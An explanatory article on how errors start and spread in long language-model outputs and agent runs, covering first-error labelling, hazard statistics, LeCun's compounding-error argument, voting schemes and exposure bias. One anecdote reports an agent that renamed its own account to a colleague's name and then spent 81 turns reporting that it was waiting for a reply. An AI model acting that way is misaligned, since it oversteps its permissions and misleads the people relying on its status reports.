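# Where errors begin in long AI outputs and how they spread

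## What counts as the first error in a long output?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each prediction therefore depends on what the model wrote earlier, including any errors. Ordinary generation never deletes a token. A model can later write "that was a mistake", but the mistake stays in the text used for every later prediction.

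A chain of reasoning (or chain of thought) is text in which a model works towards an answer before stating it. Researchers divide this text into steps, and because the division is partly a matter of choice, so is the step number they give for an error. For *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions with marked errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had another model re-divide the solutions into comparable steps, because some had constant paragraph breaks and others had hardly any.

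An agent is a language model connected to tools by a program that carries out the model's requests. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent step as a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes the thought and the action, the environment returns the observation, and the model reads it before writing the next thought. In the simplest case, the tool is a calculator, as in *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Small models write out the sum they want, a program computes it, and the result goes into the text as an observation. A coding agent does the same with terminal commands, sometimes for hundreds of steps. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and the recorded sequence of its steps is the trajectory.

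### A worked example

Take an invented problem. A market stall receives 12 boxes of 15 pens, gives 20 pens away, sells the rest at $2 each and pays $50 in rent. How much does it take home? A model writes:

1. The number of pens is 12 × 15.
2. 12 × 15 = 170.
3. After the giveaway, 170 − 20 = 150 pens remain.
4. Selling them brings in 150 × $2 = $300.
5. After rent, $300 − $50 = $250.
6. The stall takes home $250.

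The right answer is $270. The first error is in step 2, since 12 × 15 is 180. Step 3 contains an inherited error because its subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong number. This reuse of a wrong result by later steps is called propagation. Step 2 is also the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined the failure. The symptom appears only at step 6, when somebody compares $250 with the answer key.

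Lock-in is the point in a failed run after which no recovery was observed. No later step returns to the multiplication, so lock-in occurs at step 2. If the model had rechecked the product at step 3, got 170 again and carried on, lock-in would move to step 3. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term for coding agents, is explicit that no recovery was observed after that point, though one may still have been possible.

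One of their cases shows how far apart these points can be. At step 2, an agent running GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had committed to building a website in the wrong place, and the annotators marked that step as the lock-in point. The first error message appeared at step 23.

If step 4 of the pen example instead read, "Wait, 12 × 15 is 180, so 160 pens remain, and they bring in $320," step 5 would give $270 and the answer would be right. The first error would still be step 2, but the run would have recovered, with neither a decisive error nor a lock-in. This would also be self-correction, because the model found the slip without outside help. If step 5 then computed $320 − $50 as $280, the first error would be step 2 and the decisive error would be step 5, so a study of first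 errors and a study of decisive errors would report different step numbers for the same text.

### The same run under different rules

Published studies define the first error differently. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) mark the earliest false claim in a physics solution, even if the model later corrects it or it never affects the answer. In a boundary case from their annotation guide, step 2 has a body falling from height 2R when the problem gives R, and step 7 separately uses a wrong displacement that determines the final answer. Annotators label step 2. The researchers chose this rule so that annotators would not have to make a second, less reliable judgement about what caused the final result.

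Rahman and colleagues use a stricter definition. They count an agent's step as an error only if it commits to a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out recovery, yet they also treat correctness as local and count a run as recovered when it solves the task after a mistake. Under the evidence condition, which matters most for agents, a guess that was reasonable at step 4 is not an error even if step 40 shows it was wrong.

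Under other rules, the first error is the step that made the run fail. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators mark every failure, including those the agent recovered from, and then pick the earliest one it did not recover from. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) look for the origin, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. In 37 of 88 failed multi-agent runs, the origin they identified came before the step that human annotators had already labeled as decisive.

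Studies also differ in how strict they are. Zheng and colleagues count a missing but necessary justification as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues let an unsupported but plausible claim pass. The instructions in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, tell annotators to mark an error when in doubt. If one rule counts everything that another counts and more, it will place the first error in an output at the same step or earlier. Some of the disagreement about how early errors begin therefore comes from differences in the rules.

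A solution can reach the right final answer and still contain an error. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set in *ProcessBench*, annotators found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions that ended in the right answer, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems. The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models from 2024.

### Hazard and survival

To ask whether some steps are riskier than others, one needs more than a count of where first errors fall. Let T be the step of the first error. The hazard at step t is h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t), the share of runs still free of error on reaching step t that go wrong there. Survival is the share still free of error afterwards, S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). Here are 100 imaginary runs of five steps each:

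| Step | Runs still error-free on arrival | First errors at this step | Hazard | Survival after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 25% | 48% |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 36 | 9 | 25% | 27% |

The hazard goes up during a run, so a run that reaches step 5 without an error is more likely to go wrong there than it was at step 1. The counts in the third column shrink, with 36 of the 73 first errors falling in the first two steps, only because fewer clean runs are left. Statisticians call the 27 runs that end without an error censored. These runs belong in the denominators although they never supply an event. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to agents. The event is an agent's first "claim", the action that ends its episode, and the cut-off is step 20.

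First errors can cluster early even when every step is equally risky. Suppose each step in a 100-step run has a 5% chance of error if no earlier step has gone wrong. The chance that the first error falls within the first 30 steps is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Since 99.4% of runs have an error somewhere, about 79% of runs with an error have their first one in those 30 steps, and half have it by step 14. This happens because a run can have only one first error, and a later step can contain it only if every earlier step was correct. If we counted all errors, and the rate stayed at 5% after a mistake, only 30% would fall in the first 30 steps. The clustering also depends on the rate. With a 1% chance of error at each step, 41% of runs with an error would have their first one in the first 30 steps.

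*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, reports that first errors peak at steps 3 to 5 and presents this as support for the idea that early divergences are the main drivers of failure. The peak doesn't establish that, but it does carry some information. If the risk of a first error were the same at every step, first errors would be most common at step 1, so if all the runs lasted until the peak, the risk must have risen over the opening steps. First errors would become less common after step 5 even at a constant risk, because fewer runs would still be error-free.

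Even a properly computed hazard can mislead when it pools easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the runs face tasks with a 20% hazard at every step and half face tasks with a 2% hazard. The pooled hazard falls from 11% at the first step to about 4% by step 11, even though no task has become safer, because most of the runs still without an error are on the easy tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that, in a family of success curves commonly fitted to agents' results, many curves that seem to show declining risk are exactly what a mixture of constant risks would produce.

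### Dividing by the length of the run

Many studies report the first error's position as a fraction of the run's length, so an error at step 10 of 50 is recorded as 0.2. This makes short and long runs comparable, but it introduces a bias because the error can affect how long the run lasts. An error at step 7 is recorded as 0.5 if the run stops at step 14, but as 0.1 if the agent struggles on to step 70.

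As Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so the observed length of a run often reflects the error. They describe an agent that had to ask a colleague for a file location, renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 agent actions, so the mistakes came within about the first 17. Excluding the waiting makes the relative position of each mistake nearly six times as large. Failed runs often continue like this. Among the failed coding runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated, only 18% stopped promptly after lock-in.

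Such tails can affect the median position of 0.18 that Wang and colleagues report for where the fault began in 95 failed runs. Reporting plain step numbers, along with how many runs are still error-free at each step, avoids the problem.

### Who decides where the error is

Most labels come from human readers. For *ProcessBench*, three experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped the solutions on which no three of the five readers agreed, which were about 30% of the material. The remaining solutions probably lean towards errors with a clear location. Labelling is also expensive. The annotation for *MathDebugger* (2025), which included finding the earliest invalidating error in wrong answers, took 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers two months and cost about $50,000.

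Much of the difficulty in labeling steps comes from errors inherited from earlier steps. In an example from *ProcessBench*, a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2, and readers can reasonably differ on whether the algebra is correct. Many protocols therefore stop labeling at the first wrong step, as *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) did. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, label the later steps too. They accept a step that only restates the situation and reject one that uses the earlier mistake as a fact to advance the argument, so step 3 of the pen example would count as wrong.

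Language models now do a growing share of the annotation. Wang and colleagues used only Claude to annotate their runs, whereas Zhao, Li and colleagues had a model draft the labels and two people check and finalise each one. Model judges are cheap, but they can disagree badly. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the same 57 coding runs. Apart from two near-duplicate models, no two models chose the same step in more than 21 runs. The two newest judges also found a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

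Researchers can also test a step by experiment instead of judging it by reading. They resample from a prefix, which is the run up to and including that step, by restarting the model from there many times and recording how often it succeeds. If the pen problem comes out right in 90 of 100 continuations after step 1 but in only 30 of 100 after step 2, then step 2 lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. If the model nearly always caught the slip, 88 of 100 might come out right after step 2, and a plainly false step would have lowered the rate by only 2 points.

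Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs of a Qwen coding agent, rebuilding the state of the computer at each restart and using about 331 continuations per run. They call the step with the largest drop in the chance of success decisive, and they mark a point of no return where that chance stays below 15% with 95% confidence. The agent's chances did not drop at 66% of the steps that the four judges had labelled. The method's answer holds only for one agent with one budget of steps. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chances fell gradually over many steps, so no single step accounted for most of the drop. In simulated repeats of the full procedure, the method recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time.

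### What agreement means

Researchers usually test labels by having two people mark the same material independently. When errors are rare, the percentage of matches overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people who called almost everything correct would match almost always. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) report 87.3% raw agreement on steps of arithmetic and logic but a kappa of only 0.42, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement. Most of the disagreements concerned steps after an initial error, so the researchers discarded all steps after the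 first wrong one.

Annotators agree more easily on whether a run contains an error than on where it is. In the pilot study of Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a physics solution had an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step, or 64.3% allowing one step either way. They disagreed most often over exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and drops it. Rahman and colleagues report much closer agreement on agent runs, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether there was an error and 0.73 on where, though kappas and raw percentages are not directly comparable. In a six-step solution, an uncertainty of one step can move the first error from the opening third to the middle third, but it hardly matters in a run of 60 steps.

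## Does a small error rate per step doom a long output?

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models cannot stay correct over long outputs. He was speaking in *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held by New York University's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. In his posts about the debate, reproduced in Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defined e as the probability that any one token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Training can lower e, but as long as e is above zero, this probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that models would have to stop generating text token by token. He was still showing the formula in September 2025, on a slide that called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)",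 according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula also applies to steps. If each step is right with probability p, n steps are all right with probability pⁿ. A step of 20 tokens, each with a 0.05% chance of error, is right about 99% of the time.

### How far a given accuracy reaches

To find the length H at which success falls to a chosen rate s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and call H the horizon length. Rounded up to whole steps, it gives:

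| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 90% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 |
| 99% | 11 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 106 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,932 |

When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, the 50% horizon (the number of steps at which the chance of having made no error falls to 50%) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69 steps, while raising it from 80% to 85% adds about one.

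People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an early reply on the forum LessWrong, complains that even a great feat like halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of a coherent text. Sinha and colleagues see good news, because gains that look negligible on short tests can make much longer tasks possible. In early 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found that the 50% horizon on software tasks was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, a model with 99% step accuracy doubles its horizon by reaching 99.5%, and doubles it again by reaching 99.75%. Sinha and colleagues offer this as an illustration, since step accuracy fell as runs went on in their own experiments.

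Testing the formula requires success rates at more than one length, because some value of e will fit any single rate. If a model gets half of its 10,000-token solutions right, the formula gives an e of about 0.007%. Whether the same e also predicts success at other lengths depends on the formula's assumptions.

### Independent steps

In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Even with the same average accuracy per step, the share of flawless runs depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If each of 100 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs, the average accuracy per step is 99%. With independent errors, 37% of runs are flawless. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% are flawless. If no two errors fall in the same run, every run has exactly one error and none is flawless.

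Calculating survival from the hazard doesn't require independent steps. Survival shrinks exponentially if the hazard stays above some fixed level. If the hazard falls quickly enough that its sum over all steps is finite, survival levels off above zero. So LeCun's conclusion depends on how the hazard behaves in long outputs, which can't be inferred just from the fact that a model writes one token at a time.

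Long outputs can also do worse than independent errors would predict. On repetitive tasks with a fixed right answer, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy over the whole sequence stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fell faster than exponentially. The study takes this as a sign that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. The drop does show that the error rate rose with length, but length alone could raise it even if every earlier step were correct. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that on such tasks, small inaccuracies in attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, with one parameter for the underlying noise and another for the number of plausible wrong tokens, fitted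 the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on most of the tasks they tried.

### Steps of equal difficulty

Real steps differ in difficulty. For a given length and average accuracy, this lowers the chance that every step succeeds, because a product of probabilities with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. A hundred steps at 99% each all succeed 37% of the time. If 98 of them are certain to succeed and the other two each succeed half the time, the average is still 99%, but the chance that all succeed drops to 25%.

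The picture changes if the hard steps become rarer as the output grows. This is the idea behind *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), in which Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues divide the n tokens of an output into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and a remainder that grammar and nearby text largely settle. They replace LeCun's formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

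where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, which leaves the first factor to decide the outcome. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, the decay is faster than that but still slower than exponential. If k stops growing, on the reasoning that even a book-length argument turns on a limited number of decisions, then extra length costs nothing.

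With a 1% error rate at key tokens and none elsewhere, a 10,000-token output with 100 key tokens would be right 37% of the time. But in the main measurement the paper relies on, about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If that share holds at every length, the 10,000-token output has 900 key tokens and about a 0.01% chance of being right. The chance of being right still decays exponentially with length, though an output can be about eleven times longer than if every token had a 1% error rate before its chance falls to the same level.

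The 9% figure counts tokens that a model predicts much better with a long context than with a short one. The argument also needs these to be the tokens where models go wrong, and they may not be. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they argue for their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data. They make a good case that (1 − e)ⁿ is not the only possible curve, but they don't establish which curve ordinary long outputs follow.

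### No recovery

A model that writes a wrong product in the pen problem and corrects it two lines later has left the tree of correct answers and come back. One commenter under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* thought this refuted the whole argument, since the chance of a wrong final answer can rise and then fall during a chain of reasoning, while (1 − e)ⁿ, the formula's chance of a correct one, can only fall. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) keeps the formula by letting e count only errors that are never repaired. But then e no longer measures how often a model makes mistakes, because a model that makes few mistakes can have the same e as one that makes many and repairs most of them.

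Wang and colleagues separate the two in a small model with three states. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that still matters) or failed for good. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q and otherwise stays clean;
- a contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

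Take q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25. After one step, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. After two, the clean share is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25, or 94.8%. Another 5.0% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. Repeating the calculation up to step 100 for several values of r gives:

| Recovery probability per step, r | Runs not failed at step 100 | Runs clean at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
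| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 73% |

The 5% in the top row is LeCun's figure, 0.97¹⁰⁰. Every row has the same rate of new errors, so the differences between rows come entirely from repair. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails before recovering is b / (r + b). That chance is one in two when r is 0.05 and one in six when r is 0.25.

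Recovery on these terms slows the exponential decay but doesn't end it. With r = 0.25, survival halves about every 150 steps, and only 1% of runs last for 1,000. The decay disappears only if contamination never becomes permanent (b = 0). Then no run fails, and the share of clean runs settles at r / (q + r), or 89% in this example, and stays there as the output gets longer. At that level, as many runs recover as go wrong at each step. In a May 2026 post, Miranda proposes fitting this kind of two-state curve and LeCun's curve to the same data on success at different lengths, using models paired with a strict checker such as the proof-checking program Lean. The post has no results yet.

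Wang and colleagues chose their rates for illustration, and one simplification in the model probably makes long runs look better than they are. In the model, an error from 50 steps ago is as easy to repair as one from the last step, although other work may now depend on the older error.

### One correct path

LeCun's argument allows for many correct wordings, the branches of his "tree", but it assumes that an output can't recover from any error that counts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard, under which an output is acceptable if it lies within a set distance of a reference answer. That distance might come from a test suite for code and from similarity of meaning for prose.

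Allowing even a few errors makes success much more likely. With 100 independent steps and a 1% error rate, the chance of no errors is 37%, but the chance of at most two is 92%. If the number of allowed errors grows with the output, so that 2% of steps may be wrong at any length, a 1,000-step output succeeds more than 99% of the time. Longer outputs are then more likely to succeed, because the share of wrong steps settles near 1%. With a 3% error rate, the share would settle above the 2% limit, and long outputs would almost certainly fail. This way of scoring suits a long list of separate facts, but not the pen problem, where one wrong product makes the answer wrong.

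In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of LeCun tried to make the argument without the formula. He argued that if a model's predictions differ at all from the distribution of human text, a passage it writes becomes exponentially less probable as human writing as it gets longer. The post's author replied that this measures how closely the model imitates people, not whether its writing is coherent and true. That seems right, though it leaves open how well a model handles text unlike its training data.

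### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, the chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a flawless solution with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

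Their system makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because no call sees the earlier history, a long record of past work cannot confuse the model. For each move the system collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

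pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Three answers settled nearly every move, so voting only roughly tripled the number of calls, although LeCun had told the podcast that generating many candidates and choosing among them was "incredibly wasteful".

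Voting works only if the wrong answers don't agree with one another. Meyerson and colleagues checked this on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that the model got wrong in both of two independent runs. On the full puzzle, some moves were hard to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the badly formatted and overlong answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

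The formula also shows that voting favours the wrong answer if p is below one half. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. More votes didn't help on those moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Solving each move in isolation stopped working beyond 11 pieces a side, a size that takes only 143 moves to solve.

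Isolating each move was part of the trouble, since a call that includes only the current position can't reveal that an earlier move was a mistake. Whenever the model's votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it work out eight moves at a time, so that a bad move might lead to a contradiction, and then combined the votes from overlapping sequences. With this method, o4-mini reached 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so a vote among different models might get some of them right.

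The million-step result shows that token-by-token generation can produce a long, exact output. It is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary long task will succeed. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, knew in advance what counted as a step, and could count votes by exact match because each position had one right move. An agent fixing a bug has to find its own steps, and two good repairs rarely match word for word. If most of its attempts misread the bug in the same way, voting will favor that misreading.

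## Does training on error-free text leave models unprepared for their own mistakes?

LeCun's formula uses the same error rate at every step. According to an older argument, the rate should rise after a mistake because of how language models learn. In basic training, a model predicts each next token in a real text, and the training program adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. The model always predicts from the real preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier, a method researchers call teacher forcing. Training this way minimises the log loss, the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where every prefix x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ comes from the training data.

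During generation, a model builds on its own earlier output, with no real text to return to. If a model that learned from correct solutions writes 12 × 15 = 170 in the pen problem, it has to continue from a line unlike anything in those solutions. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. An unfamiliar prefix may make the next prediction worse, which would make the next prefix even less familiar. Training text from the web does contain many wrong sums and some corrections, but these are other people's mistakes and may not resemble the model's own.

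### The quadratic bound

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example and trains the learner to predict the expert's steering from the view of the road. If the learner drifts towards the verge, it sees views that the recordings don't contain. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

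Suppose the learner chooses wrongly with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations. The chance that it ever makes a first mistake is therefore at most Tε.
2. After that mistake, the recordings say nothing about how it will behave. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T.
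3. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, a learner whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would average 0.1 mistakes per run, while the bound allows 10. Real problems can come close to the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the formula for a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. With the same ε, it yields 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200. These numbers result if each slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it.

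The growth can't stay quadratic forever, because a run of T steps can contain at most T mistakes. T²ε passes that limit once T exceeds 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps in this example. The bound also assumes that the learner never recovers.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the cycle. In one of their tests, a kart-racing game, the training data come to include views from a kart already leaving the track, each labeled with the right steering.

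A learner trained this way is guaranteed to add at most uTε to the expert's total cost, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout, then hands the learner one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the learner's error rate at that step, so T handovers add at most uTε. If the expert could always undo a mistake at a cost of 3, the bound for the example above would be 0.3 instead of 10.

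That comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because the learner may find its own situations harder than the expert's and have a higher ε there. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is of the order of T and the quadratic term returns, so DAgger removes that term only where a good enough expert could recover from the mistake.

### Two measurements that disagree

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model's own text harms what it writes next by replacing that text with real text. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each test started with 20 words of a real article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the article or the model. The model then wrote 20 words, which were scored with automatic measures of quality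 and variety. Using the article's words instead of the model's improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the improvement did not clearly grow when the passages were longer.

A second test compared the model's probabilities for the next word with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for Wikipedia, so the researchers treated the 16-layer model's probabilities as true and trained a 4-layer model on text the larger model had generated. The small model's probabilities were between 0.1% and 2.7% further from the true ones after its own prefixes than after prefixes from the larger model, again with no upward trend. Shuffling the words of the prefix raised the distance by almost 90%, which showed that the test could detect damage. The damage faded as the model went on writing after a shuffled prefix, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, put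 the loss of quality from the model's own prefixes at 0.02 to 0.04 points.

The recovery the researchers observed is a return to fluent, plausible text. In one sample, the model continued an article on Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, by writing that he flew Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers" just after the war. They noticed no difference in quality between such samples and those that followed real prefixes. A model can therefore do well on this test while building on a false statement.

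Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They showed that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, so the quadratic bound applies to it. Their measure of accumulated error over the first l tokens is

AccErr(l) = (total error on the model's own text) / (average error per token on real text).

One study tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, against an oracle, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103. It measured the error at each token as the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities. The accumulated error over l tokens, AccErr(l), would equal l if mistakes did not compound, and l² in the worst case. In text generated from 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens, with a maximum length of 512, accumulated error grew nearly quadratically.

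They also calculated the excess, the percentage by which the error exceeds what it would be without accumulation. It depended heavily on how the program chose each token:

| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, keeping the five best partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
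| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |

The repetition figure for human text was 3%. GPT-2 could get stuck in a loop when it always took the most probable token, and in one continuation it kept repeating that a blockade had been broken on 23 December. Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, misses this because it is calculated from predictions on real text. It correlated almost perfectly with the average error per token on real text (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per token on the model's own text (0.40).

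"Nearly quadratic" describes the shape of the curve better than its height. An excess of 61% means 1.61 times the error expected without accumulation, while the worst case over several hundred tokens would be several hundred times that expected error. Arora and colleagues found that errors do accumulate, but far less than the bound permits.

Some of the disagreement comes from length. The excess grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so under ordinary sampling it would have been about 5% after the first 60 tokens, not far from the 1% to 3% in the earlier study. The measures also differ. A log ratio has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the total, whereas both distances in the earlier study were bounded. Arora and colleagues also compared a general model with an oracle tuned to Wikipedia, so their predictions differed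 before any mistake occurred. The oracle was also trained by teacher forcing, which makes its probabilities least reliable on the most unusual text.

Neither experiment checked facts or reasoning. In the later one, the researchers judged text from the sampling method with the least excess error to be the most coherent, but that method produced a passage about General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish". Both results concern how closely small models from 2022 or earlier imitate human writing.

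### When imitation holds up over long runs

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given and asks how much harm it can do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many complete demonstrations a learner needs, and found conditions under which the length of the task doesn't matter. Their result applies to behaviour cloning with the log loss, the same loss that language models use. It has three conditions:

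- The learner is able to represent the expert, meaning that some setting of its parameters would reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The total reward for a run stays within a fixed range from 0 to R, however long the run is. For a task that a learner simply passes or fails, R is 1.
- The number N of candidate behaviours that training chooses among doesn't grow with length. Using the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, usually helps to keep it down.

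Suppose also that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward of a learner trained on n demonstrations falls short of the expert's by at most 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n. This bound does not depend on the length T. For a pass-or-fail task with a million candidates, 14,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the shortfall to one percentage point with 95% confidence.

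The proof avoids the quadratic term by counting whole runs in which the learner and expert disagree anywhere. The two would produce identical runs until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever one is in control. If they disagree in 1% of runs, the learner's pass rate can be at most one percentage point lower than the expert's, even if the learner fails all of those runs. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, because a learner that disagrees in only 1% of 1,000-step runs needs an error rate of about 0.001% per step. Under the three conditions, longer demonstrations contain enough extra information for the learner to reach that rate.

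The guarantee is weaker under looser assumptions. If every step earns its own reward, the total reward R grows with the output length T, and so does the shortfall. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, as people do when they write, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Even then, it doesn't depend on length for pass-or-fail tasks.

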